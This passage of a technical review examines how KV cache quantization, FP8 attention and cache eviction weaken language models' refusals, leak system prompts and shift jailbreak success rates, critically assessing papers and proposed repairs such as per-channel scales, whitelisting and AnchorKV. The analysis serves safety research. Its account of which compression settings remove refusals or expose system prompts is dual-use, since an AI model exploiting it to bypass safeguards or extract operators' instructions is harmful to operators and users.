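The main test used replies that already contained 20 tokens of a harmful answer. The method cut the attack success rate from 34.2% to 5.8% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 32.4% to 5.5% on the 13-billion-parameter version. False refusals on the smaller model, as classified by a judge model, rose only from 20.0% to 20.8%. Generation took 11% less time per token on the smaller model and 29% less on the larger.

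Wang and colleagues describe the models' usefulness as largely intact, but the larger model's score on school mathematics fell from 32.3% to 26.5%, because the small model's influence adds arithmetic errors as well as refusals.

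## Refusals under quantized caches and quantized attention

A quantized KV cache changes the target model's probabilities, because the model attends to rounded copies of its earlier keys and values. Relaxed acceptance rules and sampling settings instead change how the server picks tokens from those probabilities. When the cache stores 8 bits per number, most models refuse about as often as they do without quantization. With 2 bits and simple rounding, their refusals fall by about half or more. Between these extremes, the result depends on the model and the rounding method.

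### How a server rounds keys and values

To store numbers in b bits, the server finds the smallest and largest of them and places 2^b evenly spaced levels across that range. The distance between levels is the *scale*:

s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1).

The server stores the index of the level nearest to each number and later uses the scale to convert the index back to an approximate value. The rounding error is at most about half the scale, so a single large number, by increasing the scale, makes the rounding coarser for every number that shares it.

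This matters because keys and values are vectors, and in many models a few of their positions, or *channels*, hold much larger numbers than the rest. These are called *outlier channels*. The two made-up keys below have an outlier in the fourth channel.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | −1 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 14 |
| Token B | −1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 14 |
| Either token after 4-bit rounding | −1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

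Four bits give 16 levels from −1 to 14, spaced 1 apart. The second and third channels round to 0 in both tokens, so the two keys become identical. At 8 bits the levels would be 0.06 apart, and the keys would still differ.

Using more scales also helps. *Per-tensor* quantization uses one scale per layer, *per-token* (as in the table) one per token, and *per-channel* one per channel. With its own scale, the second channel would have 16 levels between −0.4 and 0.4, about 0.05 apart, and the outlier would not affect it. *Group-64*, a common compromise, uses one scale for each group of 64 neighbouring channels.

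In the simplest design, the server stores each cached value in few bits and converts it back to 16 bits before computing attention. This saves memory and memory traffic. *Quantized attention* also does the multiplications at low precision, which speeds up the arithmetic but adds rounding errors to the queries and the attention weights.

### Refusals lost at each precision

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested the first design on 11 open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their 1,894 prompts included 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, 320 from HarmBench, and 450 prompts from XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe. They simulated quantization by rounding each key and value to lower precision and immediately converting it back, usually with one scale per token. The models used greedy decoding, and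 the WildGuard classifier labelled each reply as refusing or complying.

Their main measure is the share of a model's original refusals that turn into compliance. The table gives this share on AdvBench, with the rise in perplexity at 4 bits.

| Model | Refusal rate, 16-bit cache | Refusals lost, 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | Perplexity at 4 bits, relative to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
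| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 6,900× |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% | 1.03× |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.7% | 3.2% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 93.1% | 1.10× |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% | 1.03× |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 96.9% | 0.6% | 4.8% | 43.7% | 98.0% | 1.19× |
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8% | 0% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% | 1.09× |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 94.8% | 0% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 87.2% | 1.03× |
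| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% | 1.12× |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% | 1.02× |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 98.8% | 0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% | 1.10× |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 98.1% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% | 50.0% | 1.02× |

Qwen2.5-7B begins to fail at 6 bits, while Gemma and Llama don't until 2 bits. Operators therefore can't assume that a setting that is safe for one model is safe for another, even within a family, since the 72-billion-parameter Qwen is fine at 3 bits on these prompts.

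Xu and colleagues ran a smaller check with real low-precision storage on an AMD GPU. Qwen2.5-7B refused all 19 harmful requests with a 16-bit cache, 18 with an 8-bit integer cache and none with a 4-bit integer cache, so the collapse in refusals is not a side effect of the simulation.

### Lost refusals and gained refusals

The paper's main example is Mistral-7B, which loses 15.2% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache while perplexity rises by only 3%. The 15.2% counts the refusals that were lost but leaves out the new ones. Mistral lost 50 refusals and gained 44, so its total fell from 328 of the 520 requests with the 16-bit cache to 322 with the 4-bit cache. Mixtral lost 40 refusals and gained 40, so its total did not change.

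*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) shows why counts of label changes in one direction need a control. Kaya compressed model weights instead of caches. Copies with 8-bit weights predicted reference text almost exactly as well as the originals, but the judge's label still changed on 3% to 10% of prompts when Kaya forced the reply to begin by complying. The overall rate of harmful replies did not change significantly, so Kaya treats label changes as background and tests for a change in the rate. By that standard, the 4-bit cache hardly affected Mistral's vulnerability to harmful requests.

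When the refusal rate fell sharply, perplexity usually rose enough to signal a problem. At 3 bits, DeepSeek lost half its refusals and its perplexity was nine times higher, while Phi's perplexity was five times higher. At 2 bits, perplexity rose about tenfold or more for every model.

Yi-1.5-9B came closest to losing refusals without a clear warning from perplexity. At 3 bits, its refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 91.9% to 74.6%, while perplexity rose 26%. At 4 bits, perplexity rose 3% and the refusal rate fell by 3 to 5 points (Xu and colleagues give two figures), but on HarmBench the rate rose by 3 points. Llama's perplexity, by contrast, was almost five times higher at 3 bits, yet its refusal rate rose slightly. Perplexity is therefore a poor guide to refusals, but the results don't support the idea that models commonly lose their safety training while everything else looks normal.

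Qwen2.5-7B is a special case because the 4-bit cache damages it in general. It passed 17% of a set of formatting instructions, down from 70%, and refused 97% of XSTest's harmless requests. It may be too damaged to give useful help, even when it complies with harmful requests. However, two people labelled 200 replies from four models, counting garbled text as a refusal, and agreed with 62 of the classifier's 68 compliance labels. This suggests that some replies did help with harmful requests, though the published totals don't separate Qwen's replies from those of the other models.

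Xu and colleagues also recalculated Qwen's loss with the human labels and got 90.5% instead of 90.3%, a difference of one changed label among 515 refusals. People labelled only 200 replies across all four models, so nearly all the labels behind the new figure must still have come from the classifier, and the close match is not strong confirmation.

Their results also vary between runs more than the text suggests. For Mistral-Small at 2 bits on AdvBench, three tables give losses of 50.0%, 46.2% and 41.6%, apparently for the same condition. Repeating the runs with different random seeds doesn't measure this variation, because they used greedy decoding, which doesn't depend on the seed.

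### The geometric account

Xu and colleagues attribute the losses to where a model represents refusal. They build on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses.

The first part of the account concerns signal and noise. Suppose that an activation vector has a certain average energy (squared size) per dimension, and that the few dimensions relevant to refusal have only a fraction α of that average. If rounding adds equal noise in every direction, then

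signal-to-noise ratio for refusal = α × signal-to-noise ratio overall.

With α = 0.01, the refusal signal is 100 times more exposed to noise than the average dimension, so rounding could drown it out with little change in perplexity. Xu and colleagues say that safety features are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable, but they get this range by assuming that α lies between 0.01 and 0.001, not by measuring energies. Their proof also shows that the refusal dimensions must carry unusually little energy, not just be few in number.

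The second part concerns outliers. If a set of numbers has range R, the average squared rounding error is s²/12, where s = R/(2^b − 1). Under a shared scale, every channel gets the error that belongs to the widest one. With its own scale, a channel of range R_c gets an error in proportion to R_c². Switching to per-channel scales therefore removes this share of the squared error in the refusal channels:

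1 − (average of R_c² over the refusal channels) / R².

If the refusal channels have a range of 1 and the widest channel has a range of 10, switching to finer scales removes 99% of the error. If the refusal channels have a range of 9.5, the switch removes only about 10%. So finer scales should restore refusals in a model whose refusal channels have a small range, but do little for a model whose refusal channels are themselves the outliers.

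To find out which kind a model is, Xu and colleagues use a three-step diagnostic:

1. They quantize one layer at a time to 3 bits, leave the others at 16, and find the layer that costs the most refusals.
2. They count how many other layers also cost a substantial share of refusals by themselves.
3. In the worst layer, they compare the refusals lost under a shared scale with those lost under per-channel scales. The proportion saved is the *per-channel reduction* (PCR).

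In Qwen2.5-7B, quantizing the first layer alone flipped 33 of 48 refusals on the paper's own test set. Using per-channel scales reduced the number of flips to 15. PCR is the share of flips that per-channel scales remove, here 1 − 15/33 = 54.5%. A high PCR suggests Group-64 as the repair, while a low PCR suggests keeping the worst layers at 16 bits.

### How well the account holds up

Several results fit the outlier explanation. For eight of the nine main models, rounding only the keys caused at least 76% of the damage, and keys had much larger rounding errors than values. Xu and colleagues also tried *rotation*, which mixes the channels before rounding to spread each outlier over many of them. At 2 bits, the effect of rotation on four models followed the order of their PCR. Gemma's loss fell from 92% to zero, Mistral's from 80% to 47% and Llama's from 58% to 42%, while Qwen's rose from 80%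 to 92%. This match is unlikely to be luck, since four models can be ordered in 24 ways, though Qwen was already broken at 2 bits.

The diagnostic rests on very little data. Gemma's PCR of 100% means three flips fell to zero, and Mistral-Small's 75% means four fell to one. None of the 11 models has a PCR below 50%, so the case in which the refusal channels are the outliers is still largely hypothetical.

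KIVI is an existing method with per-channel scales for keys. Xu and colleagues say PCR correctly predicted, for all eight models, that switching to KIVI would not lose more refusals than simple rounding. Finer scales nearly always reduce the error, so almost any diagnostic would have passed this test. A harder test is whether models with higher PCR benefit more. At 2 bits, the rank correlation between PCR and KIVI's benefit across the eight models is only 0.14, and DeepSeek, which has the second-highest PCR, benefited least. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that PCR does not reliably predict how much a repair helps.

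The recommendations are not consistent either. For Yi-1.5-9B, the main rule calls for one layer at 16 bits and Group-64 elsewhere, but the results table reports Group-64 alone, and an appendix says that such a model needs more bits.

Outliers in the keys probably cause much of the damage. The evidence that rounding harms refusal more than other behaviour is much weaker, because rounding a layer badly can harm everything the model does. A tester could check this by rounding the same layer by the same amount and comparing the loss of refusals with the loss on an ordinary task.

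### Whether rounding does more than random noise

Another way to test such accounts is to replace the rounding error with random error of the same size, which Kaya did for 4-bit weights in three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. Kaya first had to find a change in refusals large enough to study.

Two of the three models changed, in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B became worse at recovering once it had begun to comply. When Kaya forced the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the share of harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2% according to a judge model, and by 19 percentage points according to human labels. Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious. It complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, but also refused more harmless prompts written in the same style. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant shift in either test.

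Kaya then built altered copies of the first two models. If W is the original weights and E is the rounding error, the 4-bit model is W + E. Three copies used a shuffled version of E, three used Gaussian noise of the same size, and one used the mirror image, W − E. Two more used half and twice the real error. The results for Llama, as changes in compliance with jailbreaks, were:

| Change to the weights | Change in compliance, percentage points |
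|---|---|
| Real rounding error | −10.3 |
| Half the real error | −5.8 |
| Mirror image | +3.7 |
| Three shuffled errors | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Three Gaussian errors | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The random errors had an average effect of −1.1 points, and the effect of the real error grew almost in proportion to its size. The pattern was the same for Qwen2.5-3B, with the signs reversed. Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the specific rounding error, not just its size.

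That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't show that rounding is worse than random noise. If a small change in the weights has a roughly proportional effect, then reversing any fixed error, even a random one, reverses its effect. To test whether rounding is worse, the real shift has to be compared with the spread of the random ones. Llama's six random shifts have a standard deviation of 5 points, so the real shift of −10.3 lies about 1.8 standard deviations from their average. With only six draws, that could easily be chance. On this evidence, 4-bit rounding behaves much like a random disturbance, and a model's refusals may rise or fall depending on the particular error.

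This would explain why tests of quantized weights disagree about the direction of the effect. Llama with half the real error is also a better example of a silent change than Mistral's cache. Its compliance changed by almost 6 points, while its ability to predict text barely changed (0.005 nats per token). Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M from llama.cpp, shifted neither model significantly.

Quantizing the cache may affect refusals differently from quantizing the weights, because the cache's rounding error changes with each prompt while the weights' error is fixed. The same control would still work if a tester added random errors, matched in size to the rounding errors, to the keys in Qwen2.5-7B's first layer and checked whether refusals fall as far as they do under real rounding.

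### Repairs

The repairs that Xu and colleagues tested work well for some models, whether or not the explanation behind them is right. These are the losses on AdvBench before and after the repairs.

| Model and precision | Repair | Extra cache memory | Refusals lost before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 bits | First two layers at 16 bits | 7% | 90.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | Group-64 | 3% | 91.8% | 2.7% |
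| DeepSeek-7B, 3 bits | Group-64 | 3% | 51.6% | 7.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 bits | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 47% | 43.8% | 6.9% |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | Group-64 | 3% | 15.2% | 7.3% |

The choice of repair matters, since Group-64 left Qwen's loss at 88.2% and protecting the first two layers left Gemma's at 79.2%. Qwen did worse with four layers at 16 bits than with two, so protecting more layers is not always better. The repairs that Xu and colleagues timed added less than 1% to response time.

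The full diagnosis takes about 35 minutes of GPU time per model. An operator could instead try both repairs on a few hundred harmful prompts and measure the outcome directly. Phi's repair seems worse than switching to a 4-bit cache, which uses less memory than a 3-bit cache with nearly half its layers at 16 bits, and loses fewer refusals (4.8%).

### Exact speculative decoding with a damaged target

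An experiment by Xu and colleagues illustrates that speculative decoding preserves any damage a quantized cache does to the target model. They used Qwen2.5-7B as the target and an unmodified 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen as the draft, with greedy decoding and up to five draft tokens per round.

| Target's cache | Refusals, plain harmful requests | Refusals, AdvBench | Draft tokens accepted | Tokens per second |
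|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 63.2% | 87.5% | 38.8% | 25.3 |
| 8 bits | 57.9% | 85.0% | 38.6% | 20.6 |
| 4 bits | 0% | 0% | 23.5% | 17.0 |
| 3 bits | 0% | 0% | 43.4% | 24.2 |

The draft model could not restore the refusals, because the target determines every token. The acceptance rate is also an unreliable sign of the damage, because it compares the draft with the target as served, not with the original target. At 4 bits the rate fell by about 40%, which an operator with a good baseline might have noticed, but at 3 bits it was higher than with the original target.

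The experiment is less reliable as a measure of speculative decoding itself. With a 16-bit cache, the speculative server refused 63.2% of the plain harmful requests, and the same model without speculation refused 94.7%. On AdvBench the rates were 87.5% and 99.0%. An exact method should have produced nearly equal rates, and rounding rarely changes them this much. The speculative runs may have used different prompts or settings, or the code may contain a bug. The sharp drop in refusals at 4 bits doesn't depend on this discrepancy, because Qwen also lost 90% of its refusals at 4 bits without speculation.

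### Two answers about FP8 caches

Operators are more likely to use an 8-bit floating-point cache than a 2-bit or 3-bit one, and two groups of experiments on the 8-bit cache appear to have conflicting results.

Xu and colleagues served Qwen2.5-7B in vLLM and sent it 100 AdvBench requests. With a 16-bit cache, the model refused 99. They then tested two FP8 cache formats: E4M3, which has four exponent bits and three fraction bits, and E5M2, which has five and two and so covers a wider range with less precision. Of the 99 requests it had refused, the model no longer refused 7 under E4M3 (7.1%, 95% interval 3.5% to 13.9%) and 30 under E5M2 (30.3%, 95% interval 22% to 40%).

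*Measurement-Validity Substrate and the Inference-Flag Safety Null Line* (Kadadekar) reports no detectable drop in refusals of harmful requests in three sets of vLLM experiments with an FP8 cache in the E4M3 format. In the largest set, which varied batch size, prefix caching and temperature, no outcome changed across 8,976 pairs of replies to harmful prompts. The only changes came from XSTest, where the FP8 cache raised the Qwen models' refusal rate on harmless requests by less than one percentage point.

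| | Xu and colleagues | Kadadekar |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-7B | Five models of 1 to 4 billion parameters (Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5, Phi-3) |
| FP8 formats | E4M3 and E5M2 | E4M3 |
| Software | vLLM 0.13.0 | vLLM 0.19.1 |
| GPU | RTX 3090 | RTX 4080 Laptop and RTX 6000 Ada |
| Scoring | WildGuard classifier | Phrase patterns and two general judge models in the main follow-up tests |

Kadadekar never tested E5M2, so no result contradicts the 30.3% figure. The remaining conflict is between 7 lost refusals in one model and none in five others. The most likely reason is the choice of model. Qwen2.5-7B was by far the most fragile of the 11 models in the earlier table, and the only one whose perplexity rose noticeably (by 6%) with an ordinary 8-bit cache.

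The spacing of FP8 levels may explain why Qwen2.5-7B loses refusals. Integer levels are evenly spaced, but FP8 levels get further apart as numbers grow. In the earlier example, 8-bit integers have levels 0.06 apart in all channels, while E4M3 has levels 0.03 apart near 0.4 and 1 apart near 14. When there is an outlier, FP8 therefore rounds small channels more finely than 8-bit integers do, but rounds the outlier more coarsely. Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.2% of its AdvBench refusals with simulated 8-bit integers and 7.1% with E4M3, which is consistent with its behaviour depending on precise values in the outlier channels. These experiments did not test this explanation directly, and the two figures come from different software.

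The scale could also matter. E4M3 can't represent numbers above 448, so a server that stores very large keys without a suitable scale will clip them. Clipping can't be the whole explanation, because E5M2 can represent numbers up to 57,344 and still lost more refusals than E4M3.

Scoring alone is unlikely to explain a gap of this size, but Kadadekar's results are weaker evidence than one would expect from so many replies. On two of the four standard prompt sets in the second experiment, every model refused every request under both caches. That is surprising for models this small, since the refusal rates on AdvBench in Kadadekar's speculative decoding test ranged from 79% to 98%. The scorers may have counted some other replies as refusals. It is also surprising that none of the 8,976 pairs showed any change, because the experiment included temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, where random sampling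 alone should sometimes turn a refusal into compliance.

The equivalence tests are weaker evidence than they seem. Kadadekar reports that all 12 combinations of model and prompt set in the second experiment were equivalent within 3 points, based on bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the observed differences. But six of the 12 had no changed outcomes, and resampling a list of zeros always gives zero, so those six had to pass however few prompts they contained.

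A single experiment could settle most of this by running Qwen2.5-7B and one of Kadadekar's models in the same version of vLLM, with both FP8 formats and both default and calibrated scales. All 520 AdvBench prompts would be enough to measure a 7% loss well, and people should read every reply whose label changes. The experiment would also need repeated runs with the 16-bit cache to measure the noise floor, as in Rane's tests. If only Qwen lost refusals, the model would be the cause. If calibrated scales restored the refusals, the problem would be clipping or poor use of the format's range.

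### Attention arithmetic in few bits

Attention has two large multiplications. The first, of the query with the keys, produces a score for each earlier token. The kernel then turns each score into a weight,

weight = exp(score − m),

where m is the highest score so far. The second multiplication uses these weights to add up the value vectors, and the kernel divides the result by the sum of the weights.

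SageAttention, a family of quantized attention kernels, handles outliers by subtracting the average key from every key before the first multiplication. This shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, so the final weights don't change. In the earlier example, the average key is (−1, 0, 0, 14). Subtracting it removes the outlier and leaves (0, −0.4, 0.3, 0) and (0, 0.4, −0.3, 0), which even 4-bit rounding would keep distinct. This works only for outliers that are similar across tokens.

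*P-Cast Precision in FP8 Attention* (Lau, 2026) analyses a different problem in the second multiplication. FlashAttention-3, a later version of the exact FlashAttention kernel, has an FP8 mode that converts the weights to E4M3 before multiplying them by the values. E4M3 rounds any number below 2^−10, or about 0.001, to zero. A token's weight therefore becomes zero if its score is more than 10 × ln 2 ≈ 6.93 below the maximum.

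Scores that far below the maximum are common because many models give the first few tokens, called *attention sinks*, scores that are typically 6 to 13 above the rest. A kernel that reads the text from the beginning processes these tokens first, which sets m so high that most later weights round to zero.

Lau simulated this for 4,096 tokens with four sink tokens. When the sinks scored 7 above the average of the non-sink tokens, 82% of the non-sink tokens' weights became zero. The non-sink tokens had together held 52% of the total weight, and Lau multiplies the two figures to estimate an information loss of 42%. This overstates the loss, because the smallest weights become zero first. If scores follow a normal distribution, as Lau assumes, the zeroed weights made up roughly a quarter of the total. The kernel still divides by the full sum, which it keeps in FP32, so this share is missing from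 the output rather than redistributed to the remaining tokens.

Two changes prevent most of this. The kernel can multiply every weight by 256 before converting it and divide the result by 256 at the end. This moves the cut-off from 6.93 to 12.48 below the maximum, and no weight in the example rounds to zero. Multiplying by a power of two adds no rounding error because it changes only the exponent. The kernel can also read the text from the end, so that it processes the sink last. By then it has already added up the other tokens in FP32 and only has to rescale the total.

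FlashAttention-3 makes both changes. SageAttention2 multiplies by 448 instead of 256, which preserves slightly smaller weights but rounds some larger ones more coarsely. A kernel from Tencent, where Lau works, used no multiplier until this analysis led its developers to adopt 256. Kernels described as "FP8 attention" can therefore lose very different amounts of information. At moderate sink strengths, Lau found that the fixes reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 3 to 10.

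These tests measure numerical error on simulated data, so they don't show what happens to refusals. Kadadekar's experiments may come closer to showing this, because vLLM's FP8 cache setting also switches the attention arithmetic to FP8. Xu and colleagues' FP8 test can't have included FP8 attention arithmetic, since the RTX 3090 has no hardware for FP8 multiplication.

A tester could isolate the effect of the arithmetic by comparing refusals under three configurations: a 16-bit cache, an FP8 cache that the server converts back before attention, and full FP8 attention. The prompts should include long system prompts with a safety rule in the middle. Each token of such a rule may receive only a small share of the attention, and a kernel without Lau's two fixes rounds small weights to zero first.

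## Refusals and jailbreaks when cache entries are dropped or merged

Quantization makes a token's cache entry less precise, but eviction deletes it, so the model can no longer attend to that token. If the token belonged to a safety rule, the model may ignore the rule even though the operator's prompt still contains it. Experiments show that eviction makes models ignore some system instructions much sooner than others. It is less clear whether eviction also makes models help with harmful requests, partly because some of the evidence comes from searching for refusal phrases. Eviction can change the wording of a refusal without making the model comply.

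### How a server chooses what to keep

Most eviction methods give every cached token a score, keep the K tokens with the highest scores and delete the rest. They usually do this separately in each layer and attention head. The methods differ mainly in the score:

- *StreamingLLM* has no score. It keeps the first few tokens, which act as attention sinks, and a sliding window of the most recent ones.
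- *H2O* adds up all the attention that a token has received so far.
- *SnapKV* adds up only the attention from the last w tokens, called the observation window. It then gives each token the highest score among its neighbours, which tends to keep runs of adjacent words.
- *TOVA* drops the tokens with the lowest attention weights.
- *K-Norm* ignores attention and keeps the tokens with the shortest key vectors, because short keys tend to attract more attention.

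Merging replaces several cache entries with one, typically an average of their keys and values, whereas eviction deletes entries. If the entries for "do not reveal" are merged, the model can still attend to the merged entry, but its averaged value may represent none of the three words well. The merged entry can also receive too little attention. Two entries with equal scores together get about twice the attention of one, so merging them roughly halves their share unless the server corrects for it. The experiments below all test eviction, and their results may not carry over to merging.

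### How a rule disappears before the question does

Suppose a hospital's chatbot receives a 100-token prompt made up of a system prompt that forbids giving doses of prescription drugs, a leaflet the user has pasted in, and a final question asking for a dose. The server keeps 30 cache entries. The SnapKV column uses made-up attention weights, and the last column shows the result of keeping the same share of every part.

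| Part of the prompt | Tokens | Kept by a sliding window | Kept by SnapKV | Kept with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening markers | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Rule about doses | 16 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Pasted leaflet | 60 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| User's question | 20 | 20 | 14 | 6 |

The sliding window deletes the whole rule because the rule is neither at the very start nor near the end. SnapKV could have kept it, but drops most of it because the last words of the question attend mostly to the leaflet and to each other. The model then has a question and some text about doses, but almost no trace of the rule.

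How much of the system prompt's rule remains also depends on when the server drops cache entries. If the server processes the whole prompt first, the model computes the question's keys and values while the rule's entries are still in the cache, so those keys and values can carry some of the rule's meaning. If the operator compresses the system prompt in advance and reuses it for many users, the model processes each later question without the deleted entries.

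### Ignored instructions and leaked system prompts

In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested compression in advance. They ran the five methods listed above on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B with greedy decoding. The prompts came from a modified version of IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as answering in a particular language.

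Different kinds of instruction failed at very different rates. Under StreamingLLM, Llama followed language instructions almost perfectly at low compression but soon stopped following them as compression increased. Failure rates differed even when a prompt contained only one instruction, because some instructions are harder to follow with words missing. The differences were larger and appeared at lower compression in prompts with several instructions, where the method can delete more of one instruction than of another. Chen, Geh and colleagues call this uneven deletion *eviction bias*.

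The researchers then tested whether a system prompt stays secret. Each system prompt had a *defence*, which told the model not to disclose its instructions, followed by a *directive*, which gave the task instructions. A simulated user asked the model to repeat all previous instructions. The researchers measured leakage with ROUGE-L recall, the share of the directive's words that the reply reproduces in the same order.

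With little compression, the models kept the secret. Leakage rose sharply as the server deleted more entries, then fell again at very high compression. A leak requires the defence to fail and the directive to survive, so one can approximate it as

leakage ≈ chance that the defence fails × share of the directive that the model can still repeat.

With made-up numbers:

| Entries deleted | Defence fails | Directive still repeatable | Leakage |
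|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 60% | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| 95% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

Leakage falls at the most extreme compression because the model has lost the secret along with the instruction to keep it, so the fall does not mean that safety has recovered. An operator who tests only mild and extreme compression would miss the range in between, where leakage is worst. Ordinary quality checks would miss it too, because the models still followed the directive well at compression levels where they leaked it.

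The order of the instructions matters because of eviction bias. With the defence first, most methods kept much more of the directive than of the defence. StreamingLLM and SnapKV had the strongest bias and leaked the most. When the directive came first, the models followed it much less well, though the pattern did not reverse completely. Deleting equal shares of both parts is not enough by itself to prevent leaks. K-Norm deleted nearly equal shares but still leaked and performed poorly, because it often deleted the words that mattered.

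Chen, Geh and colleagues tested two repairs that don't change the total number of deleted entries. *Whitelisting* protects the key sentence of the defence from deletion. *Fair eviction* gives each instruction a share of the cache proportional to its length, as in the last column of the hospital example, then applies the usual method within each instruction. The table gives the average of the gain in directive accuracy and the reduction in leakage for compression between 40% and 70%. The maximum score is 1.

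| Method | Whitelisting, Llama 3 | Whitelisting, Qwen2.5 | Fair eviction, Llama 3 | Fair eviction, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.220 | 0.183 |
| SnapKV | 0.051 | 0.124 | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| TOVA | 0.028 | 0.070 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| H2O | 0.020 | 0.114 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| K-Norm | 0.001 | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.014 |

StreamingLLM gains the most, as expected from its strong bias. The paper describes the improvement as consistent, but in 5 of the 20 cases the published spread is larger than the gain. Both repairs slightly reduce how well the model follows the directive. They add some computation when the server compresses the prompt but none during generation. Whitelisting also stops working above 70% compression, where the protected words no longer fit in the cache. Someone also has to mark where each instruction begins and ends, which is feasible for a fixed system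 prompt but difficult in a live conversation.

These results concern secrecy and formatting, not refusals of harmful requests. Even if eviction removes an operator's rule about doses from the cache, the model can still refuse to help build a weapon, because it learned that refusal in training and eviction doesn't change the weights.

### Jailbreaks under eviction

A jailbreak prompt usually consists of a harmful request and a wrapper meant to get round the model's refusal. Eviction can remove parts of either. If it breaks the wrapper, the attack may fail. If it removes the words that make the request recognisably harmful, the model may stop refusing, and if it removes the whole request, the model has nothing harmful to answer. These different outcomes could explain why studies disagree about whether eviction makes jailbreaks more or less likely to succeed.

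Ni and Lao (2026), in *AnchorKV*, found that compression made jailbreaks succeed more often. They attacked Llama-3.1-8B with prompts from a second model trained to write fluent jailbreaks. For compression they used FastKV, which processes all tokens up to a chosen layer and passes only the most important ones, here 25%, to the layers above. FastKV raised the average attack success rate over ten random seeds from 44.0% to 50.6% when the attacker was also a Llama model, and from 29.9% to 63.2% when it was a Mistral model.

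Ni and Lao offer two explanations. The wrapper may attract so much attention that FastKV drops the harmful words, leaving too little evidence for the model to refuse. Alternatively, the model may lose the content of the prompt and fall back on stock text, such as a list of mental-health resources unrelated to the question. Because they scored replies by phrase matching, such a list could count as a successful jailbreak.

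Gupta's 2025 report, *The Safety Tax of Cache Compression*, also found that eviction weakened safety. It proposes pinning the tokens of the safety policy so that the server never deletes them. Pinned tokens take up cache space, so if the cache has room for 1,000 entries, a 600-token policy leaves only 400 for everything else. *When Efficiency Meets Safety*, a 2026 benchmark by Ma and colleagues, however, finds that compression defeats some classes of jailbreak and strengthens others. It proposes a repair named Safe-CAM.

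According to Ni and Lao, an earlier paper on a defence named RobustKV found that SnapKV at typical compression rates barely changed the success of attacks that use optimised suffixes or wrappers found by automated search. RobustKV uses eviction to stop jailbreaks. A successful wrapper tends to draw attention away from the harmful request, so the request's tokens rank low. RobustKV deletes the lowest-ranked tokens, typically 20%, which removes the request. An attacker can write a wrapper that keeps attention on the request, but this makes the request easier for the model to recognise and refuse.

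One paper attributes weaker refusals under eviction to the low ranking of harmful words, and another attributes blocked attacks to the same thing. Both could be right at different compression levels. Dropping a few words that reveal the harm may hide it from the model, while dropping the whole request leaves the model nothing to comply with. FastKV also changes the computation more than deletion after prefill does, because the model's upper layers never process the dropped tokens.

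### The AnchorKV repair

Ni and Lao repair FastKV by changing its scores. They first compute a "harm direction" at layer 15: the average key vector of harmful prompts minus that of similar harmless ones. This direction separates the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.996 on held-out prompts (1 would be perfect and 0.5 chance). The new score for each token is

score = a − λ · m · h,

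where a is FastKV's original score, m is the average of those scores, h measures how far the token's key points in the harm direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first four tokens and the 30% with the highest original scores are exempt.

The next table gives the attack success rate and the average score on LongBench, a set of 16 long-document tasks. The uncompressed model scored 49.23 on LongBench.

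| Penalty λ | Attack success rate | LongBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary FastKV) | 68% | 47.64 |
| 0.3 | 34% | 47.55 |
| 1 | 15% | 47.48 |
| 10 | 13% | 46.57 |
| 100 | 55% | 44.81 |
| 300 | 78% | 43.68 |

λ = 1 looks like a better choice than the λ = 10 highlighted in the paper. It lowers the LongBench score by 0.16 points instead of 1.07, and its attack success rate is 15% instead of 13%, a difference of only about two of the 104 test prompts, measured with one random seed. Very large penalties remove so much of the prompt that the attack success rate rises again.

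The penalty meant to restore refusals makes FastKV more likely to drop harm-related words, yet the paper's first explanation for the weakened refusals is that FastKV already drops those words. If that explanation were right, the penalty should weaken refusals further. It may instead work like RobustKV, by removing the request, or it may push the model towards stock refusals. Testing it on harmless prompts that sound harmful would help to show which, since LongBench doesn't measure over-refusal.

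The published settings are also inconsistent. If FastKV keeps 25% of tokens and the top 30% are exempt from the penalty, the penalty only lowers the scores of tokens that FastKV would have dropped anyway, so it could not change the selection at any value of λ. The sweep must have used a higher retention rate or a smaller exemption, and the 68% baseline may not be comparable with the earlier 63.2%.

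### Refusals without refusal phrases

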